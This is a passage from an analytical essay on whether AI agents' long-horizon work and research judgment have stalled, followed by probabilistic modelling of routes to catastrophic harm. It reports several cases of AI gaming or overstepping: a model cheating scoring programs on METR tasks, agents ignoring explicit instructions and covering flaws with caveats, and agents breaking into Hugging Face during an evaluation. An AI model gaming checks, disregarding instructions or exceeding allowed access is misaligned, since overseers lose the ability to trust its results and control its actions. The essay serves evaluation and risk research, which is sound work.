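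The evaluator should also fix the success rate in advance, because the same results can show a breakthrough at one rate and a stall at another. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (The Decoder, December 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had set a record with a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models.

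### How the test can mislead

Scores on a benchmark may stop rising because it has become too easy. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 out of 15 on the AIME, which left room for less than one more correct answer, so later models' scores would barely rise however much their mathematics improved. When the leading models all score just below the maximum, the flat scores are probably due to the test rather than a stall in ability.

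When a model nears the ceiling of the available tasks, the interval around its estimated time horizon becomes very wide. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't to bracket its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, so its upper limit was unclear. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The interval for Opus 4.6 in February was so wide that it was compatible with both almost no progress since January and more progress than she had forecast for the whole year. METR (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities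 relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Evaluators can add harder tasks so that a test can measure stronger agents, but that changes the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and 30% of the tasks are hard. Its overall success rate is 62%. Its successor succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, but 60% of the tasks are now hard, so the overall rate falls to 52% even though the agent has improved at both kinds. Reporting the two kinds separately would reveal the error. Running the old agent on the new mix would too, because any change in its score would come from the tasks.

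METR faced this problem when it revised its task set in January 2026. It hadn't run pre-2023 models on the new set, so it combined their old results with newer models' results on the new set. The combined trend had the same doubling time as the original, which is some evidence that the revision didn't distort the long-run trend, though the two trends share their earliest points. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, so a similar check is needed again. Moving from benchmarks to records of real work would be a more drastic change. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, a benchmark-based estimate for September 2026 was 133 times OpenAI's internal one, so joining those two series would show a collapse that didn't happen.

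People may also dispute what counts as success. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, shares Naam's concern about relying on tasks that a program can score. TechRadar reports that work OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. Such problems may distort the measured level of an ability without distorting its measured growth. If lenient scoring doubled every model's measured horizon, for example, the doubling time would stay the same. The trend becomes misleading when the error changes from older to newer models, perhaps because newer ones have learned to pass the scoring program without doing the work properly. Reviewers can check for this by examining successes from older and newer models without knowing which model produced them. If they reject a larger share of the newer models' successes, some of the progress is spurious. Hendrycks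 and colleagues suggest rephrasing test questions slightly to see whether a model has merely trained on similar ones.

People may have to score research judgment, and there may be no earlier trend to compare their scores against. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. METR would have to repeat the exercise to find out whether this is changing.

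Finally, extra computing can hide a stall. A newer agent that makes ten attempts at a task where its predecessor made one can score higher even if each attempt is no better. Evaluators can detect this by comparing agents at the same cost per task. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a related measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the expert on smaller budgets and worse value on larger ones.

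METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated, with great uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. METR let each of six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. The newer models' progress didn't come simply from a larger budget, at least in this contest.

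OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. Its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, and the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose by 62% between September and October. That spending is measured per researcher, not per task, and researchers were also running more agents. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents working at once by mid-October. Without the cost per task, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from extra computing. Even if all of it did, the agents could still do more for anyone willing to pay, so evaluators should report progress both at a fixed cost and without a cost limit.

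## Evidence on whether long-horizon work and research have stalled

By late November 2026, neither long-horizon agency nor research judgment met the test for a stall. Agents could complete longer and longer tasks, although they improved much faster on benchmarks than in real work. There is less evidence on research judgment, because hardly anyone has measured it twice in the same way.

### Time horizons on METR's tasks

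METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the time horizons of public models. METR doesn't test every model, so a gap in the record isn't a sign that progress has stopped. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR gave only a lower limit because it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had.

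METR's June result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is much harder to interpret. The estimated horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A model cheats if it gets the scoring program to pass its work without doing the task as intended. The two estimates are about four and a half doublings apart, which is about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Depending on the scoring rule, the result could be reported as either a decline or a leap from Mythos Preview's 16 hours.

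On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on its longer and more open-ended tasks. The horizon was growing quickly, doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold in a year. That is well above METR's long-run trend, a doubling every 196 days, which would give less than fourfold growth in a year. It is somewhat slower than the 89-day doubling time since 2024 that METR calculated in January, which would give about 17-fold growth, but METR's later correction lowered the newest models' horizons.

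Some doublings of the AI time horizon can be harder than others, even if the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relationship between the time a task takes a person and its difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth of earlier years may have come from crossing this easier range. Above 30 minutes, Fithian's curve is close to the straight line METR assumes, so the easier range below that can't explain the more recent doublings.

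The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected in May that METR's headline figure requires only 50% success and covers only software development. He saw plenty of room for improvement on the same tasks at 80% or 95% success. Reliability matters a great deal for an agent working alone, since few employers would leave a project to someone who fails half the time. But the objection doesn't show that progress has stalled, because it concerns the level of ability rather than its growth. Witkin, another critic, accepts that METR's 80% horizons have grown at a similar rate to its 50% horizons.

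Witkin mainly objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic. METR has acknowledged that none of its original tasks involves cooperating or competing with other agents and that few penalize mistakes. Real jobs are often less clearly defined. Lee adds that it may be unclear what needs doing, that the goal may change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. An agent could improve quickly at METR's tasks but slowly at jobs like these.

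### Unaided work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's records of its own agents are more realistic because the tasks were work its researchers wanted done. OpenAI reported that between March and October 2026, the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

A rough calculation can convert these rates into time horizons. Treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, which are their midpoints on a doubling scale. Then fit the kind of curve METR uses, in which the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount b each time the task length t doubles:

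ln[p / (1 − p)] = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the success rate and a sets the overall level. The two success rates for each month are enough to determine a and b.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than on METR's tasks but still fast. The 80% horizon hardly grew. The agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail, but not much more reliable on short ones. The two 80% figures are less trustworthy because they come from extending a curve fitted to tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour.

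The agents' success also depends heavily on the kind of work. They did best at monitoring training runs and worst at writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, they also did well at answering technical questions (72%) and badly at building environments for training and testing models (29%). Ease of checking doesn't fully explain this pattern, because a program can check much of what inference code is supposed to do. The agents may also lack context about OpenAI's large internal systems, another of Toner's causes.

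Such large differences strengthen OpenAI's warning about changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose the agents always succeed at 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If easy tasks rose from about 22% of the total to 60%, the overall success rate would double from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. That would be a very large shift in seven months, and some evidence suggests the mix changed in the other direction. In its September report on the same subject, OpenAI found that researchers were increasingly giving agents longer and higher-level work, which should make the mix harder. The true improvement could therefore be larger or smaller than the published one.

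According to the September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully for researchers over the previous six months. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out cases with an uncertain outcome. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is compatible with an unaided success rate of only 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, because the definition allows people to direct the intern.

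### Ramez Naam's comparison of benchmarks and real work

Naam argues that benchmark trends are badly misleading about what AI can do at work. He compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with the 80% horizons that the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index would predict. The predicted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The original projections in AI 2027, an influential scenario of very fast AI progress, are even further off, at 111 and 114 times the companies' figures.

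Naam's ratio of 133 comes from using the best index score available on 1 September instead of matching the models. That score predicts an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing this by 133 gives an internal horizon for OpenAI of about 12 minutes, close to the 13 to 16 minutes in the table above. The internal horizon was growing more slowly than the projected one, so the gap was widening.

The size of the gap depends partly on how Naam estimates the benchmark horizon. He converted his figure of 26.7 hours at 80% success from the index, rather than taking it from a METR measurement, and he responds to the objection that the index may not be the ideal measure. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. If that horizon had doubled every four months, it would have reached about three hours by 1 September, or roughly 16 times OpenAI's internal figure. That is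 still a large gap, but much smaller than 133 times. OpenAI's figure of around 12 minutes is fragile too. If OpenAI's tasks behave at all like those Fithian studied, the time a task takes humans has little effect on its difficulty at around that length, so a slightly better agent could have a much longer horizon.

Another objection is that some of the tasks may have been impossible, for example because a necessary file didn't exist or the idea the agent had to implement couldn't work. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon on that work. METR chooses tasks that can be done, so impossible requests would make real work look harder than METR's tasks and could also keep the 80% horizon low even as agents improved.

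Naam also considers whether Anthropic might simply be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. He uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published comparable figures, and he criticises it for that. METR's staff saw Anthropic's internal data, and Mowshowitz quotes them as saying they heard that AI was speeding up research there mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions. A large Anthropic lead in unaided AI work therefore seems unlikely.

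Naam makes a good case that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how long agents can work reliably in a company, but he doesn't show that long-horizon agency has stopped improving.

### Whether long-horizon agency has stalled

AI agents' ability to complete long tasks shows no sign of stalling on METR's tasks. In real work at OpenAI, agents are still much weaker than benchmarks suggest, but this is a lag rather than a stall, because their success on long tasks has been rising quickly.

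Reliable unaided work comes closest to having stalled. If OpenAI's 80% horizon had doubled every four months, it would have grown from 13 minutes in March to about 43 minutes in October, compared with the 16 minutes calculated above. That looks like a sharp slowdown, but each month's horizon is calculated from only two success rates, which is too little data for the uncertainty interval that the test requires. The four-month doubling time also comes from METR's tasks rather than OpenAI's own earlier record, and there has been no second flat period. OpenAI could make a stall much easier to confirm or rule out by publishing success rates for a fixed set of short tasks, after removing the impossible ones.

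### Research judgment at METR and OpenAI

METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. One was the exercise in designing evaluations. Newsroom America reported that it produced nothing useful, though press accounts differ. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI, told MIT Technology Review that the weak results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him and that much more work was needed.

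These results show a weakness at one date. Even if METR repeated the design exercise, a real improvement might not show up immediately, because a design that is nearly good enough to use and a hopeless one both count as not useful. Scoring designs on several qualities, such as whether the evaluation measures what it is meant to measure, would reveal smaller gains.

OpenAI asked its researchers who had supplied the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November. Their answers allow a rough comparison over time. According to Infobae, researchers in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, credited people with all the central ideas they identified for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea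 was his own, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning, and in safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

This is the best sign so far that AI's contribution to research ideas is growing, but it is weak evidence because it relies on the recollections of a few people, who may give themselves too much credit or be too impressed by a helpful conversation. It also doesn't measure judgment very directly. If Codex suggests twenty changes and a researcher recognises one as good, the researcher is supplying the judgment.

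The researchers still value the agents highly. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. But most of them still think that they, rather than the agents, come up with the important ideas. Similarly, OpenAI's September report found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of its agents' output, even though every category of work had grown since January. That fraction measures what researchers choose to delegate, so habit could keep it low even if agents became good at planning.

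### Two research papers by AI agents

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a more direct test of open-ended research that Peter Kirgis and colleagues ran in July 2026. They found two unpublished AI papers and asked the researchers who wrote them to set out the main questions. They then gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars in computing and model credits to answer them. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online. The original researchers, who had spent months on these questions, reviewed the results.

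The reviewers unambiguously rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the necessary engineering. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar results. Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs to find out what went wrong. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model credits unspent.

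The agents had tools for reviewing their own drafts, and these reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their results instead of looking for better ones, which suggests that they find it easier to spot a flaw than to decide that a week's work needs a new direction. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. Some of the failure was therefore in long-horizon agency rather than research judgment, though the experiment can't completely separate the two.

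Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The detailed logs make the results more informative than the two rejections alone. But without earlier agents' attempts at the same questions for comparison, the results don't show whether AI research is improving.

METR's test on the contest to train a small language model does allow a comparison, and only the newer models made real gains. The Decoder reports that the contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle be used, but that many weren't very original. He praised one clever low-level improvement by GPT-5.5. Because the contest has an objective score, the agents could test whether an idea worked, so they needed less judgment than Kirgis's agents did.

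### Original results in mathematics

Mathematics is the best evidence against a general stall in research. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems written by expert mathematicians, with answers a program can check. In late 2024, the best models solved about 2% of them. Epoch AI added a harder set, Tier 4, in July 2025, when the best score on it was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that set, and Epoch AI declared it too easy to measure further progress.

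These problems have known answers, but AI is now also producing new mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI said results without such proofs could contain errors.

A model that writes hundreds of new mathematical results can do some kinds of original research. Mathematics differs from the work in Kirgis's experiment because the model can check whether a proof is valid without waiting for an experiment or a reviewer. Checking a proof doesn't establish whether the theorem was worth proving, though, and some true theorems interest no one. The results therefore show that AI can reach new conclusions when it has a reliable test of success, but they are much weaker evidence that it can choose a worthwhile question or recognise a promising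 result without such a test.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the main evidence that AI is speeding up AI research as a whole. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate of 1.9 times from Anthropic's own benchmark index is within that range. According to the other Infobae article, METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause.

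The result depends on models the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw data on three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's previous estimate, which didn't include these models, was 1.7 times. Mowshowitz concedes that with public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that its rate didn't otherwise change.

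Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR staff examined internal data for about eleven weeks and held around 15 interviews, but Anthropic had the right to redact what they wrote, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* says that METR's team had some disagreements about the findings. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

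In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight. Anthropic's overall progress had only doubled. One possible reason for the difference is that people were still doing the work that AI couldn't speed up. If AI made half of a project 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times faster. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main limit on progress.

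The acceleration is compatible with AI having poor research judgment, because people can choose the experiments while agents code and run them. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### Whether research has stalled

AI progress on research with checkable results has not stalled. AI systems became much better at mathematics within two years, and even the low end of METR's range for Anthropic is above the earlier rate of progress on well-specified tasks.

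The numerical test can't yet show whether research judgment has stalled, because it needs an earlier trend and most of the available evidence is single measurements made by different methods. A lag is the most plausible description, since AI is weaker at choosing research directions than at carrying them out, and OpenAI's pretraining researchers gave it more credit for ideas in November than in September. But if METR repeated its evaluation-design task over the next two years and models made no progress, today's results would fit that stall equally well.

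### Earlier predictions of a plateau

Predictions that AI progress would stall have often failed. In 2022 Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and in late 2024 many articles reported that progress had stalled, only weeks before OpenAI announced o3. Around the same time, the mathematician Terence Tao expected that AI would be unable to solve the hardest FrontierMath problems for at least several years. In less than two years, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of an even harder set. Specialists who expected continued progress have also been too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted that AI would speed up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

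Marcus says that his essay was about the limits of pure scaling, which means improving models only by making them larger and training them on more data. He thinks much of the recent progress has come from adding tools such as code interpreters. OpenAI has since published figures that partly support this distinction between scaling and other sources of progress. The figures are for log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before, so lower is better. It reflects pretraining but not the later stages of training. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason at length before answering.

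So there may have been a real plateau in one part of AI development while AI abilities kept improving. The plateau ended when the measure started to improve again with GPT-5.3, and by GPT-6.2 it had improved greatly. The flat period may not have reflected a technical limit. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception, which suggests that OpenAI could have made more progress in pretraining by building larger models. Ord suspects that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI took the measurements, and the company admits that it used only a small amount of test text.

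Predictions of fast progress have also failed. AI 2027, for example, overestimated progress on real work. Most of the plateaus that AI later moved past were on benchmarks with checkable answers, where developers could see a weakness and train against it. Moving past those plateaus is therefore better evidence against a stall in long-horizon agency than against one in research judgment.

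## Working out which abilities each route to harm requires

If long-horizon agency or research judgment stalled, the effect on catastrophic risk would depend on which routes to harm need that ability and who else could supply it. A route to harm is a sequence of steps that each require some ability. For each step, an analyst has to ask whether the AI has the ability, whether a person taking part has it, and whether someone without it could buy or borrow it.

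### Ladders and gates

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares this to climbing a ladder to reach a gate. Reaching the gate means a particular harm has become feasible for a particular actor. The rungs are what the actor needs to get there, such as expertise, money, equipment, staff and access. A high gate represents a harm that is hard to bring about, which isn't necessarily a worse one.

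Most actors already have some of what they need to cause harm. An expert has knowledge, a criminal organisation has staff and money, and a state has laboratories and legal authority. AI adds only the abilities an actor lacks, so the same system can help a novice a great deal and an expert hardly at all. But if a harm also requires rare materials or facilities, the novice may still be unable to cause it, while a well-equipped laboratory might have needed only one more ability.

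Some routes to harm also require things other than AI abilities. AI can write propaganda, for example, but that doesn't give the propagandist the trusting audience they need. A stall in AI abilities makes no difference to whether these other requirements are met.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) also separates actors by what they already have. It lists AI abilities that should trigger stronger safeguards, and it treats advising a non-expert on a chemical or biological weapon as a different danger from helping a moderately resourced state programme deploy far more damaging ones. The non-expert needs help with nearly everything, while the state already employs scientists and would need AI to do something they can't.

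In misuse, the person who wants to cause harm can also fill gaps by hiring someone or using other software. An AI system acting against its developers would have to persuade, pay or deceive someone into helping, though in some domains it may not need much help. Musheno cites OpenAI's agents, which completed many of the steps by themselves when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. In structural risk, the firms or armies that adopt AI already employ people who can do what it can't.

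### Multiplying the chances of success

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, put numbers on routes to harm. They estimate the harm from a scenario by multiplying how often someone attempts it, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage that a success does. They then break the chance of success into steps. If every step is necessary, the chance of completing the route is the product of the chances of completing each one:

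P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

To show the effect of a stall, the model also needs a rule about who performs each step. A person working alone has chance *h* of completing a step, and an AI working alone has chance *a*. When they work together, we can assume for simplicity that whichever is better at the step performs it, so the chance is the larger of *h* and *a*.

The choice of steps affects the estimate, because every extra step lowers the product. Murray and colleagues keep dividing a route until an expert could estimate each step. They leave out steps that would be helpful but not necessary, and they avoid listing the same cause of failure twice. If an analyst counted one 10% chance under two names, the estimate would be ten times too low.

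Murray and colleagues intend the method for misuse and loss of control, and don't claim that it fits diffuse, structural harms such as disruption of the labour market. These harms usually involve no single attempt that succeeds or fails, and depend more on whether AI is good enough for many organisations to adopt.

### An example with four steps

Suppose a route to harm has four steps, which require specialist knowledge, software skills, persuasion and sustained execution (long-horizon agency). An amateur is persistent but has little expertise. The AI has expertise but little persistence, and its successor improves at everything except sustained execution. This example is made up and doesn't describe any real attack.

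| | Knowledge | Software | Persuasion | Sustained execution | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur alone | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8% |
| Earlier AI alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.3% |
| Amateur with earlier AI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Later AI alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 7.3% |
| Amateur with later AI | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 58% |
| Later AI without the stall, alone or with the amateur | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 66% |

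The stall holds back the AI acting alone far more than it holds back the amateur. If sustained execution had also improved to 0.9, both would have had a 66% chance of success. The stall lowers the amateur's chance by a ninth, because the amateur can supply the persistence, but it lowers the AI's chance by eight-ninths.

The AI's own chance of completing the route still grows almost sixfold, from 1.3% to 7.3%, because three of its four abilities each improve by a factor of 1.8 (1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 is about 5.8). The danger can therefore keep growing when one ability stalls, but the stalled ability caps it. Even with perfect knowledge, software and persuasion, this AI would complete the route only 10% of the time.

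The assisted amateur's chance of success grows by the same factor, so an analyst who compared only growth rates would miss the effect of the stall, which appears in the absolute chances. The amateur with AI remains eight times as likely to succeed as the AI alone, and the amateur's chance rises by 48 percentage points, compared with six for the AI alone.

The example also shows that the limiting ability depends on who is involved. Perfecting a step that now has chance p of success would multiply the chance of completing the route by 1/p, so perfecting the weakest step helps most. That step is knowledge for the amateur alone and sustained execution for the AI alone, and perfecting it would raise the chance of success tenfold in either case. When the amateur works with the later AI, each is strong where the other is weak, so their weakest step has a chance of 0.8, and perfecting it would raise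 their chance of success by only a quarter.

The cap applies to each attempt, so it doesn't limit the total harm. Ten independent attempts with a 7.3% chance each would produce at least one success about 53% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because an AI's repeated attempts tend to fail together and a failed attempt may alert defenders. But a better chance of success could attract more attackers, which Murray and colleagues also expect but don't include in their model.

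### When the steps are not independent

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models treat the chances of success at different steps as independent, and that this is rarely justified. An AI that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) explains that multiplying the figures for each step gives the exact chance of completing them all if each figure is the chance of completing that step given that all the earlier ones have succeeded. Ordinary benchmarks don't provide such figures because they test each ability separately.

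The error can be large. If a different route has four steps and each succeeds 50% of the time, multiplying gives about a 6% chance of completing all four. But if half the targets are easy, with a 90% chance of success at every step, and half are hard, with a 10% chance, the actual chance is about 33%, even though each step still succeeds 50% of the time on average. This is because an attacker who gets past the first step is probably facing an easy target and will probably get past the rest.

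Anterola and colleagues provide a real but imperfect comparison. Multiplying published estimates of the success rate for each phase of a ransomware attack gave an overall rate of 8.4%. In tests on a simulated corporate network, Claude Mythos Preview completed an entire 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, about seven times that rate. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the lower end of the 95% interval is 26%, still well above 8.4%.

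Dependence between steps may explain some of this gap. The estimates and the tests also concern different attacks, and success on a simulated network doesn't directly measure success against real companies. When Anterola and colleagues varied the two phases that seemed to fit the test least well, the product ranged only from about 5% to 12%, so those two phases alone can't explain the gap.

If the table gives the chance of completing each step by itself, the chance of completing all four can't exceed the chance of completing the hardest, however the steps depend on each other. The later AI alone therefore has at most a 10% chance of success. By the same rule, the amateur with the later AI has at most an 80% chance. This pair's failure rates are 10%, 10%, 10% and 20%, which would ruin half of all attempts if the failures never coincided and fewer if they did, so its chance of success is at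 least 50%. The stall leaves the AI alone far behind the assisted amateur in every case.

The sixfold growth is much less certain than the cap. Suppose the earlier AI would complete the other three steps in every attempt where it could manage the sustained execution. It would then already succeed 10% of the time, and its successor would do no better.

### When abilities overlap

Sustained execution partly consists of the other abilities, though the example treats it as separate. An agent that knows more and writes better code will make fewer mistakes on a long task, so its sustained execution might not stay at 0.1 while the other abilities rise to 0.9. A strong ability can also shorten the route. An AI that is good at software might write a program to handle the repetitive parts of a long job, leaving itself fewer decisions to get wrong. In both cases the stall would hold back the autonomous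 route less than the table suggests.

The rule for combining a person with an AI is also too simple. People don't always know whether they or the AI are better at a step, as when the Boston Consulting Group consultants accepted GPT-4's wrong conclusion. An amateur may be even less able to spot a bad answer, or may lack the skill to carry out good instructions. However, if a person and an AI can both attempt a step and can recognise success, they may do better together than either would alone. If each has an independent 50% chance of success, at least one will succeed 75% of the time. The 58% figure could therefore be too high or too low.

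The best remedy is to test people and AI together. Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests evaluators could run in practice. In one, an AI would guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as producing a weapon of mass destruction. Such a test is slow and expensive, but it measures the chance of completing the whole route, including the effects of any dependence between steps and any trouble the amateur has using the advice.

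A more detailed model isn't necessarily better. An analyst may have to estimate how the steps in each pair depend on each other, and a four-step model has six pairs while a ten-step model has 45. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the available data justify so much detail, which can give a false impression of accuracy. Jackson and colleagues also point out that models can produce different estimates of a risk and still lead to the same conclusion about which measures would reduce it most. Similarly, the four-step model is more useful for comparing routes than for predicting how often any of them will succeed.

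### When the list of abilities is wrong

Analysts may not know which abilities a route requires, particularly if nobody has ever completed it. Suppose the route in the example didn't need sustained execution. The later AI's chance of success would rise from 7.3% to 73%, while the assisted amateur's would rise only from 58% to 73%. Estimates for an AI acting alone therefore depend heavily on whether the stalled ability is necessary. Analysts can also overlook a necessary step, which would lead them to overestimate the danger.

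Karnofsky suggests that evaluators can save effort by testing for a prerequisite of a dangerous ability. If an AI fails the easier test, that is evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability too. This inference is sound only if the route to harm depends on the ability tested and nobody else can supply that ability. For example, if an AI can't work unaided for a week, that is some reassurance about what it could do alone, but very little about what it could do for a patient attacker.

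An ability correctly identified as limiting a route to harm may later stop limiting it. Anterola and colleagues argue that in biological misuse, AI's gains in providing information may add little while the hands-on stages remain difficult. But they treat this as a temporary assumption that needs monitoring, because automation could turn some physical difficulties into problems that AI can help with. Progress in a related technology could therefore make a stall in AI less protective.

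### All of the abilities or any one of them

Multiplying is appropriate when a harm requires all of several abilities. If any one of them is enough, the calculation changes. For independent alternatives, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If any one of the four abilities in the example were enough to cause the harm, the later AI would succeed at least 90% of the time, however weak its sustained execution. In such cases the strongest ability sets the minimum level of danger, so a stall in another ability offers almost no protection. The weakest ability limits the danger when a harm requires all of them.

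Many routes combine the two patterns, because every step is necessary but some can be completed in several ways. An intruder has to get into a computer system, for instance, but could do so by deceiving an employee or exploiting a flaw in the software. If a step has three independent options, each with a 20% chance of success, and the attacker can try them all, the chance of completing it is 49%. Anterola and colleagues warn that treating such a step as if it had only one option underestimates the risk. Sometimes choosing one option rules out the others, perhaps because a failed attempt would expose the attacker. Murray and colleagues model that case separately, since the attacker gets only one chance.

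An attacker can also swap one whole route for another. An attacker who knows that AI is poor at sustained execution can look for a plan that needs little sustained work. If such a plan had a 30% chance of success, it would matter far more than the longer route, which has a 7.3% chance. No analyst can list every plan, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current estimates are effectively lower bounds.

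Whether uneven abilities make AI safer therefore depends on which pattern applies. If a catastrophe requires many abilities together, an AI may be safer than it looks, because it could be weak at one that nobody has thought to measure. If one or two abilities are enough, the AI may be dangerous despite low scores on the others. Karnofsky allows for this in his list of six abilities, which includes much cheaper persuasion and much faster discovery of software vulnerabilities. Any one of them would call for stronger safeguards, even if the AI lacked the other five.

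### A rising general floor as a warning

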